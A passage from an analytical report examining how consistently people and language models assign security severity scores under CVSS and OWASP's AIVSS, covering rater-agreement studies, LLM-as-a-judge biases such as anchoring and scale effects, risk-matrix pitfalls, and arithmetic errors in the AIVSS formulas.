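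The studies conflict on whether experience helps. Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with years of work, while Wunder and colleagues found no effect. Both could be right, because many participants in the first study were students, whereas everyone in the second already used CVSS. Experience might help beginners learn the basics and then stop helping, particularly with a question like scope, which even experts cannot settle. Hiring experienced assessors therefore does not guarantee that they will agree.

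### The same people nine months later

Wunder and colleagues asked some of the participants to rescore two weaknesses after nine months, mixed with two new ones. Of the 59 who took part, 68% gave at least one of the two rescored weaknesses a different severity level.

| Weakness | Same level | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 of 32 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its version | 21 of 32 | 5 | 6 |
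| Acrobat | 15 of 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection | 12 of 27 | 8 | 7 |

The 68% is the share of participants who changed at least one rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the group had not become stricter or more lenient. If everyone had been equally likely to change a given rating, about 68% of participants would have changed at least one, which matches the actual share, so a few careless people don't explain the result.

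An assessor's inconsistency over time limits how well two assessors can be expected to agree. If one would give the same weakness a different severity level next year, the other cannot reliably match that assessor's rating now.

### Whether CVSS 4.0 helped

CVSS 4.0 replaces the yes-or-no scope question with three questions about the impact on other systems. As OWASP explains in version 0.8 of AIVSS, which requires CVSS 4.0, assessors rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the vulnerable system and then for other systems. They still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

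There is little evidence so far on whether assessors agree more under CVSS version 4. The FAU laboratory behind the 196-person study invited CVSS users to take part in its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but its summary page, *Consistency of CVSS*, has results only for version 3.1. At least one user, who scores flaws for a software project, has found the new questions just as confusing. In a forum post, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, this user could not see how cross-site scripting, one of the cases that divided people over scope, harms the browser as a separate system.

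Official bodies also disagree under version 4.0. For CVE-2024-7450, NIST, which runs the NVD, and the organisation that published the flaw agreed on eight of eleven questions. On the other three, the publisher expected a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and NIST expected a high one. If the flaw harms no other system, the publisher's answers give a score of 5.3 (medium) and NIST's give 8.7 (high). None of the three questions replaced scope, so even a perfect replacement for scope would not have prevented this disagreement. One case cannot show how common such disagreements are.

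Two recent studies cover many more flaws but do not settle the question about version 4.0. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined how consistently organisations used version 3.1 to score flaws with identical descriptions. Oracle, which had many such flaws, scored them consistently, but some organisations had too few for a firm conclusion.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, which rates the severity of a flaw, with other scoring systems, including EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Kappa between CVSS and EPSS was 0.00 and alpha was −0.45. These figures measure agreement between scoring systems, not between assessors. A severe flaw may be unlikely to attract attackers, so the two systems can differ without either being wrong. Alpha is lower than kappa, probably because one system gives much higher scores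 overall, which alpha counts as disagreement but kappa allows for.

### Trials with AI threats

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on AIVSS itself. It studied 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments for users. One rater scored all 48 with AIVSS 0.5, and then eight other people from universities and industry independently scored 25 of them. Each of the eight scored the same five threats plus ten of the other 20, which gave 120 ratings. For each threat, they answered the 11 CVSS 4.0 questions and scored the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the final score and severity level.

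Pairs of participants reached the same severity level 92% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original rater's level. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but the uncertainty was large because there were only 25 threats (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). Aviv and colleagues' main statistic, Gwet's AC2, was 0.98. AC2 is less sensitive than kappa when one severity level is much more common than the others, and they used quadratic weights, which give substantial credit for neighbouring levels.

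These results are good, and much better than the CVSS studies would suggest. But they apply only to the final severity levels, and people can reach the same level with quite different factor scores. In this study, raising one factor from 0.5 to 1.0 added only 0.24 to the final score. If Ana's final score is 5.0, Ben could score eight of the ten factors 0.5 higher and still get 6.9, which is also medium.

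The participants also had more help than most assessors. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified the system design for each threat. The researchers had added their own rules for two factors. One rule reserved self-modification for agents that can alter their own code, prompts, settings or policies while running. Assessors who have only OWASP's later examples, which score self-modification inconsistently, might agree less.

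Agreement was lower in a study of individual scores. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors rate 15 security controls, such as rate limits on user requests and incident response plans, in each of two open-source AI projects. (This is Yixuan Huang of the University of Southampton, not Ken Huang of OWASP.) They scored each control from 0 to 3, with higher scores for stronger controls. Both assessors examined the same frozen copy of each project, and the rubric specified which files to inspect.

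The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one point in 29. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, so the choice of statistic matters as much as it did for Ana and Ben. In nine of the 18 matches, both gave 0. In the other 21 cases, at least one assessor gave credit for a control, and the two agreed in only nine. They apparently found it easier to agree that a control was missing than to agree on how strong it was.

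The assessors disagreed most over whether one project scans its code for vulnerabilities, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues explain that documentation sometimes describes a practice that nothing in the project enforces. The early AIVSS rubric is ambiguous in the same way, because it lists defences without specifying whether a written policy counts.

The two studies used different rubrics, which may explain part of the gap between 60% and 92%. But some gap is likely whenever a formula combines many scores and sorts the total into a few wide levels. Reporting agreement only on final levels can therefore hide differences in how assessors interpret individual items.

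### The AIVSS contributor survey

OWASP surveyed AIVSS contributors in December 2025 on the relative severity of the ten core risks to AI agents. They consistently put access control violations first, followed by attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation. Cascading failures and untraceability came lowest on average. OWASP describes the survey as "an external validation signal", although the respondents had contributed to the project. Its account of the survey gives neither the number of respondents nor a measure of how far they agreed.

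A ranking cannot show whether people would give the same scores. If Ana scores three risks 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and Ben scores them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, they rank the risks identically but differ by 0.5 on the severity of each. The respondents also compared broad categories, such as "tool misuse", without applying the rubric to a particular system, so the survey could not show whether they understood the rubric's wording in the same way.

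The survey results may even be a sign of disagreement. OWASP reports that the average scores of the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, and concludes that the risks are closely connected. But averages also bunch together when people disagree. If half the respondents rank a risk first and half rank it last, its average is in the middle. If everyone ranked the risks in the same order, the averages would cover the whole range. With a spread of 31%, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, could be at most 0.24. This calculation would not apply if respondents rated each risk separately, and OWASP doesn't explain exactly how they answered.

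The survey also conflicts with the experts' ranking, which the final scores of OWASP's ten examples roughly follow. Goal manipulation is last in the ranking but in the survey's top three, while cascading failures are third in the ranking but near the bottom of the survey. The ranking therefore supports the scores less than it seemed to.

### How far the CVSS results apply to AIVSS

Some of the CVSS results apply directly to AIVSS 0.8, because every AIVSS assessment starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. Disagreements about where the vulnerable system ends may matter even more for AI agents. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents, and there could be many. In *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, 29 master's students adjusted CVSS scores for particular networks and found the guidelines significantly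 harder to apply when the network was divided into segments. An agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment system poses a similar problem.

The comparison with early AIVSS is less direct, because a CVSS assessor chooses among two to four answers about one known flaw, while an early AIVSS assessor chooses among eleven numbers to describe how well a whole system resists a type of attack. Exact agreement should be rarer in early AIVSS, though many disagreements might be only 0.1. Agreement on the ten factors in version 0.8 probably falls between the two, because some factors are easier to check than others.

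Scores given at work could be more consistent than those in the 196-person study. Its participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas assessors at work usually know more about the system. For 55% of the participants, colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Training and discussion may also help. But a typical CVSS assessment takes only about five minutes, so many people may not think much harder at work than they did in the survey.

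The nine-month results matter most when an organisation rescores a system after fixing it, as OWASP recommends. In the CVSS study, 24 of the 118 repeated ratings fell by at least one severity level although the weaknesses had not changed. If AIVSS assessors are similarly inconsistent, about one in five unrepaired weaknesses would appear to have improved. A drop from high to medium is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked unless testing also shows fewer successful attacks.

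## Language models as assessors

Language models can also act as assessors, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". They are useful for studying how worked examples affect scores because a model can score the same case many times without retaining its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore change one line of the instructions, run the model again and compare the scores.

The prompt usually has four parts. With early AIVSS and the furniture shop's agent, they would be:

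1. **The task:** read the case, explain your reasoning and return one number from 0 to 1.
2. **The rubric:** the bands for prompt injection.
3. **The scored examples:** the cases at 0.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.
4. **The new case:** a description of the agent, including its filter, its output checks and the 2 successful attacks out of 40.

The model then returns a short explanation and a score. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for early AIVSS, so most of the evidence comes from models that scored essays, computer code or answers to questions.

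### Changes to the rubric

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe using a model to score a financial advice assistant and finding by accident that adding a single example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then had five models score about 5,400 answers from 1 to 5, changing only how the prompt was presented. The table shows how often the scores from two of the models changed on the largest set of answers.

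| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Rubric is in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letters replace the numbers | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals replace the numbers | 17% | 33% |
| Prompt includes a reference answer marked 5 | 46% | 36% |

Reversing the rubric changed some of GPT-4o's scores, but most of the changes were small, averaging 1.2 points. The new scores also matched human scores slightly better than the old ones, so the order seems mainly to have affected close calls. Even small changes would matter to a company that repairs every system above a fixed score.

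The last row differs because a reference answer gives the model new information. References marked 5 generally brought the models closest to human scores. But with references marked 1 to 4, three of the five models tended to repeat the reference's score. Three of the four examples in each early AIVSS item are away from the ends of the scale, so they might similarly draw a model's scores toward their own, unless their effects partly cancel out.

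These models are from 2024 and 2025, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score descriptions still influenced six models, in ways that varied by model. When one prompt contained several criteria, their order also affected the scores, which is a reason not to put all 39 AIVSS items in a single prompt. The study ran the rubric in several orders, with each score appearing equally often in each position. Averaging the results should cancel out much of the effect.

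### Favourite numbers

The range of the scale also affects the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 1, then converted both to a 100-point scale. On an instruction-following test, 28% of the scores differed by more than 10 points, or one 0.1 step on the AIVSS scale. In all six tests, the average was 0.5 to 4.4 points lower on the 0-to-1 scale.

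One cause is that models give certain numbers disproportionately often. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers, apparently because it is a round number near the top. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues largely fixed this on one set of maths problems by telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct answer. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 65% to 3%.

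OWASP could have applied the same fix to early AIVSS by describing a system that deserves 1.0. Kim and colleagues did not test detailed rubrics, though, which may already make scores steadier. Stronger models were generally less sensitive to the scoring range. Changing the range from 0–5 to an unusual 0.74–1.48 shifted 13% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of scores from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

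Some models use very few of the values on a scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written comments were coherent legal analyses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models' scores clustered near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied. A model that scored this way would use only two or three of the eleven values in early AIVSS, though neither experiment used decimals from 0 to 1.

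It is less clear that a coarser scale would help. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on three scales. The models agreed with the students most on the 0-to-5 scale, less on the 0-to-100 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. If coarser scales improved agreement, it should have been lowest on the 0-to-100 scale. The scales also allowed fractions, so the study tested the range of scores rather than the number of possible scores. It therefore offers little support for the three-point scale in AIVSS 0.8.

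Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examined the probability of each score a model might give, instead of a single score. The spread of these scores correlated weakly, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, with how much human assessors disagreed. If a model gives a system 0.3 on one run and 0.7 on the next, a person should probably review the case.

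When a model gives several estimates in a single reply, each estimate can influence the next, unlike estimates from separate runs. In one experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), asking models to attach a weight to each estimate increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Irrelevant numbers and earlier scores

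Language models show anchoring effects too. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114," and then asked a question such as how much a pelican weighs. The irrelevant numbers clearly affected 68% of the questions for the small Llama-3.2-1B, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering. For other questions, they first asked whether the answer was above or below a given number, as in the classic experiments on humans, and these anchors usually had more effect.

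The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, but they were also among the largest and most capable models in the study, which could explain the result instead. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by matching reasoning models with close relatives that do not reason, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. Across seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, anchors moved answers by an average of 16% of the scale, and more reasoning did not reduce this. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift in all five scenarios, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, and five scenarios are too few to be sure of such a small effect.

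In the experiment closest to AIVSS, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5 with a rubric divided into bands. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from values below 4. Across 192,000 calls, these additions lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Averaging repeated scores does not remove the effect, since the researchers ran each version of the prompt 100 times per text and setting.

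Anchoring may not explain all of this effect. In a closer test on one text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score, but whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. If the model were simply anchoring, 1.0 should have lowered the average more than 3.9 did. The model may instead have treated any low score as a sign that an earlier reader had found a fault, which would be reasonable if the score were real.

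Warnings had mixed results. On another text, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with an instruction to ignore earlier scores and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse the text step by step. But the warning helped when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 items from a company's messaging campaigns into three categories. Without the warning, seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, whereas with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label.

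When an organisation uses a model to rescore a repaired system, leaving the old score out of the prompt is safer than warning the model about it. This only requires deleting a line, whereas human scoring would need a second assessor who hasn't seen the old score.

Newer models can resist an anchor in a simple prompt and still follow one in a longer task. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found no measurable anchoring in Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in a passive condition. When the models searched for information themselves, the effect was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that scores a company's chatbot by searching its documentation is closer to the search condition, so a test with one short prompt could miss the anchoring.

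A model that responds little to anchors can still be inaccurate. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely followed misleading statements about how many errors a passage contained. Two Gemini models responded much less to these statements but still reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

### Reproducing expert CVSS scores

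CVSS offers a more direct test of models as security assessors because experts have already used it to score many thousands of flaws. There is also a practical need for automated scoring, because NIST stopped scoring most newly published flaws in April 2026, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026).

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models descriptions of more than 31,000 security flaws and asked them to choose a value for each of the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares GPT-5 with a rule that always picks the most common value.

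| CVSS question | GPT-5 correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

The 85% for attack complexity is only one point above what answering "low" every time would score. GPT-5 had the most trouble with availability and privileges (whether an attacker needs an account), details that descriptions often omit. Dixit and colleagues trained a small model on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on flaws from 2024. It also did worst on privileges.

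Adding more examples to the prompt did not always help. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested prompts with zero, two, five and ten examples on 6,000 flaws, and the prompts with two examples worked best. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o was given 24 examples but made larger errors than specialised models with enough training data.

"Correct" here means matching the published answer, which may be wrong or disputed. The models may also have remembered some of these answers. Accuracy rose sharply when Jafarikhah and colleagues included a flaw's official identifier, because the models could then recall the published answer. They removed the identifiers for the main test, but a model may still recognise a well-known flaw from its description.

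Dixit and colleagues' results also bear on whether an assessor should choose the number directly, as in early AIVSS, or let a formula calculate it, as in CVSS. Before training, their small model's stated score matched its own eight answers for only 3.4% of flaws. Its stated severity levels were correct 21% of the time, compared with 44% for levels calculated from its answers. But the stated scores were closer to the official ones, with an average error of 1.6 points instead of 2.1. The formula's main advantage is that a reader can see which answer caused a strange score.

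Training raised the accuracy of the severity levels to 70%, but the trained model overused the most common critical score, 9.8. It gave that score to 20% of flaws, compared with 10.5% in the official database. Fewer than half of the flaws it rated critical were officially rated critical.

### Repeated scores and panels of models

A model that returns the same score every time may only be repeating an error in the examples. Suppose a company asks a model to score thermometer encoding ten times using early AIVSS, which lists this broken defence as an example of a strong one, at 0.2. A model that follows instructions will probably return 0.2 each time, but the repeated scores add no evidence that the defence works.

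The company can check for this by removing the example or changing its score. If the model's score changes accordingly, it came from the rubric rather than from the model's own knowledge of the defence, and the agreement between the ten runs is no evidence that the score is right. The company would still not know the right score.

Asking several different models is better, though less so than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' answers on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent assessors:

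effective assessors = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent assessors. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Language models also share errors when they score software flaws under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models, and all six gave the wrong availability rating for 28.7% of flaws. The best methods of combining the models raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%.

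One likely reason that language models make the same mistakes is that developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves, which particularly favours models from the same provider. Choosing different providers doesn't solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even different kinds of model from different vendors made errors in the same places and agreed with each other more than with human labels.

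Missing information is another cause, and adding more models does not fix it. If a description omits whether an attacker needs an account, every model has to guess, and the guesses will often be the same. Likewise, nine models given only the bank chatbot's documentation would probably produce the same mistaken 0.2 as the human assessors.

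## What happens when scores are multiplied, added and sorted into levels

After a person or a model scores the items, a formula combines the scores into one number, which determines the severity level. That number can be misleading even when every item score is sound, because the formula adds and multiplies scores that may give only a rank order.

### The relabelling test

Ordinal scores support a conclusion only if it stays the same when the numbers are replaced with any others in the same order. If the conclusion changes, it came from the choice of numbers and not from anything the assessor learned about the system.

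Suppose the furniture shop can buy a new agent from either of two suppliers. On three items, an assessor puts agent A in the low, low and critical/high bands, and agent B in the medium, medium and low bands. The shop averages each agent's scores.

| Numbers for low, medium and critical/high | Average for A | Average for B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
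| 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.33 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 | B |

All three rows respect the early AIVSS bands. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them doesn't stop the ranking from reversing. A gets 0.036 and B gets 0.032 in the second row, but A gets 0.028 and B gets 0.072 in the third.

Some conclusions are the same in every row. Agent A always has the worst single item, and agent B always has the worse middle score. The first fact favors B and the second favors A, so the shop can't tell from the test which agent to buy. If one serious hole is enough for an attacker, the worst item is probably the better guide.

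Even this assumes that "medium" is equally bad on every item, which the early rubric does not establish. If the shop may relabel each item separately, it can safely call one agent more vulnerable than another only when that agent is at least as bad on every item and worse on at least one.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine ordinal ratings in a risk matrix, a table that turns a word for likelihood and a word for severity into a level of risk. The best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), compared these levels with the underlying quantities. It found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

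A small matrix that splits probability at 50% and loss at $500,000 shows how the errors arise. It rates a threat low if both values fall below these lines, high if both fall above, and medium otherwise. Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss.

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $400,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
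| 5% | $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

A company that deals with medium threats first would leave the largest expected loss until last. The three threats follow a common pattern, in which likely events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox showed that under this pattern a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it can rank risks less accurately than a random ordering would.

A matrix can still separate the largest risks from the smallest if its designer follows certain rules, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. For example, the top level must not share an edge with the bottom level. It also must not appear in the column for the least likely threats, because some of those have a probability close to zero. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal ratings with numerical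 ranges and probability distributions. That is sound advice where the data exist, but nobody has reliable probabilities for most attacks on AI agents.

### The argument over the CVSS formula

In "Time to Change the CVSS?", a 2021 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Jonathan Spring and colleagues objected to similar arithmetic in CVSS 3.1. The answers to a CVSS question have an order, but the standard gives no reason why an attack from an adjacent network should count as 0.62 and a local one as 0.55. The formula combines these numbers with those for unrelated questions, such as how much data an attacker could read. Spring and colleagues compared the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". TechTarget reported co-author Art Manion's call to replace CVSS scoring in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

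Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) give the best defence of the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They accept that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. On this view, the formula is meant to reproduce expert judgement, and its parts need no justification if the ranking is right. The designers built it in roughly this way. They sorted real flaws into severity levels, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that fitted.

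Mell and colleagues tested how well official CVSS scores match expert judgment. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 common combinations of answers, two at a time. These combinations cover 90% of the flaws recorded in the US national database. The researchers merged the comparisons into one ranking, then adjusted the official scores as little as possible to make them agree with it. The official scores differed from the adjusted ones by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one combination moved to a different severity level.

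This is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' judgment, though choosing the closest matching scores makes the agreement look slightly better than it is. The study did not test whether the maintainers are right, or whether the formula works for the 2,430 other combinations that describe some damage. A rough formula can still be useful if somebody checks its output against a ranking made without it, but OWASP reports no such check for either AIVSS formula.

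### Early AIVSS multiplies nine scores

With the weights that OWASP suggests as a starting point, the early AIVSS formula is:

score = (0.3 × base + 0.5 × AI-specific + 0.2 × impact) × temporal × mitigation

| Part | How to calculate it | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Multiply the weights for five questions taken from CVSS, then multiply by a "scope multiplier" | 1.06 |
| AI-specific | Multiply nine category scores, then multiply by 1.0 to 1.5 for the model's complexity | 1.50 |
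| Impact | Average four ratings from 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| Temporal | Reduce the score if, for example, nobody has proved that the attack works | 1.00 |
| Mitigation | Use 1.0 for strong defences and up to 1.5 for weak ones or none | 1.50 |

(OWASP never defines the scope multiplier. The 1.06 assumes that it can reach 1.5, the highest weight for scope.)

The rubric groups its 39 items into nine categories, such as model robustness, data sensitivity and governance. Multiplying the nine category scores magnifies small differences. Nine scores of 0.5 give only 0.002, nine scores of 0.8 give 0.134, and nine scores of 0.9 give 0.387. Since OWASP uses both 0.8 and 0.9 for its worst examples, a writer's choice between them could have nearly tripled the AI-specific part of the score.

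A single 0.0 makes the whole product zero. If a company's model handles only data that is provably anonymous, tamper-proof and of verified origin, data sensitivity scores 0.0. The AI-specific part of the score is then zero, even if anyone can hijack the model and nobody monitors it.

Multiplying the scores doesn't suit these categories, because an attack doesn't need a weakness in every one. An attacker who wants to hijack a chatbot, for example, doesn't need its owner to have poor audits and a badly documented training set. Multiplication would make sense if the scores were probabilities and an attacker had to get past nine independent barriers in a row, since a perfect barrier anywhere would then stop the attack.

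### Every system rates "low"

The highest values in the table also set a ceiling on the final score:

(0.3 × 1.06 + 0.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 1.00) × 1.00 × 1.50 = 1.90

The worst possible system therefore scores 1.9 out of 10. OWASP invites organisations to adjust the weights, but if the weights add up to one, the highest possible score is 2.25 (1.50 × 1.50), with all the weight on the largest part. The medium level starts at 4.0, so no system can reach any of the upper three severity levels.

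The likely cause is a lost scaling factor. CVSS 3.1 multiplies four similar weights together too, but then multiplies the result by 8.22 to put it on a larger scale. OWASP copied the weights without the 8.22. It also instructs assessors to cap the base part at 10, which suggests that the writers expected much larger numbers. (The document describes a separate environmental score that can exceed 8, but the final formula doesn't use it.)

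Stretching the scale so that the worst system gets 10 would fix the low maximum but not the problem caused by multiplication. A system with 0.8 in all nine categories and the worst possible value for everything else would get a stretched score of 4.9. With 0.9 in all nine, it would get 6.4. Both scores are medium, although every category score matches OWASP's description of a critical or high vulnerability.

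### Reworking OWASP's sample assessment

The sample assessment in the early rubric has the same problem and also contains some mistakes. Its nine category scores are 0.75, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.55, 0.6, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.644. Their product is 0.040, which the complexity multiplier of 1.4 raises to 0.056.

| Quantity | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| AI-specific | 0.095 | 0.056 |
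| Impact | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Final score | 0.323 | 0.226 |

The final calculation, with a temporal value of 0.97 and a mitigation multiplier of 1.4, is:

(0.3 × 0.099 + 0.5 × 0.056 + 0.2 × 0.543) × 0.97 × 1.4 = 0.23

The printed total doesn't follow from the printed parts either. Using 0.095 for the AI-specific part gives a total of 0.25. OWASP presents the assessment as a short computer program, but the program can't have produced the figures, because it stores answers as words such as "High" and would stop with an error when multiplying them.

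The sample also adjusts for attack complexity in the wrong direction. It assumes that the attack is less complex in this company's environment, and CVSS gives less complex attacks a higher weight, 0.77 instead of 0.44. But the sample halves the 0.44 to 0.22, which lowers the score. With 0.77, the final score would be 0.33, which is close to the printed figure only by coincidence.

No correction, including these, can change the severity level. OWASP places the system in the low category even though 11 of its 15 item scores are in the critical/high band, so a reader who saw only the final level would have no reason to fix anything. The AI-specific part is supposed to have half the weight but supplies only 17% of the sum inside the brackets.

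### The formula in version 0.8

Version 0.8 starts from the flaw's CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's powers:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

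In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1. The assistant scores 1.0 on six factors, 0.5 on autonomy and 0.0 on the other three, for a total of 6.5.

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

This formula is a clear improvement because it can use nearly the whole range from 0 to 10, and a factor of 0.0 no longer cancels the other nine. But OWASP calls the uplift amplification, so it should be zero when there is no flaw to amplify. Instead, the formula adds it even when there is almost no flaw. If the assistant's owner fixed the flaw completely and its CVSS score fell to 0, the formula would still give 6.3. An agent with 1.0 for all ten factors would get 9.7, which is critical, for a flaw that does no damage.

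This problem affects OWASP's advice, even though OWASP surely doesn't intend anyone to score a flaw that no longer exists. OWASP warns owners that patching a flaw like this one "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk" unless they also restrict the agent. The formula makes that true of the score, but it doesn't show that the actual risk would remain. Restricting the agent may well be wise, because developers can't reliably patch prompt injection, but that reason comes from experience with attacks, not from this calculation.

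The mitigation factor also limits the maximum score. With partial defences, the maximum is 10 × 0.83, or 8.3, so no such system can be rated critical. With strong defences, it is 6.7, so none can be rated high. The tool-misuse example would score 6.6 with strong defences, even though its CVSS score is 9.4 and OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor". Moving from weak to partial defences would lower the severity level in nine of the ten published examples, so the choice between those two ratings matters far more than most of the factor scores.

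### Half a step on one factor

With the default multipliers, raising or lowering one factor by half a step changes the final score by 0.0485 × (10 − CVSS score). The change is 0.03 for a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and 0.38 for one with a score of 2.1, so agreement on the factors matters most for flaws with low CVSS scores.

| Example | Sum of factors | Final score | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
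| Goal manipulation, as published | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |
| Goal manipulation, one factor half a step lower | 6.0 | 6.7 | Medium |
| Memory manipulation, as published | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Memory manipulation, one factor half a step higher | 8.0 | 9.1 | Critical |

These differences are realistic. The published goal-manipulation score already depends on a self-modification score that departs from OWASP's definition. In the memory example, OWASP scores non-determinism at 0.5 because the agent varies somewhat in how it uses what it retrieves, but another assessor could reasonably choose 1.0. The other eight examples stay at the same level after any single half-step change. One half-step down brings the critical-systems example to exactly 9.0, though, and a second would lower it to high.

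### An average under another name

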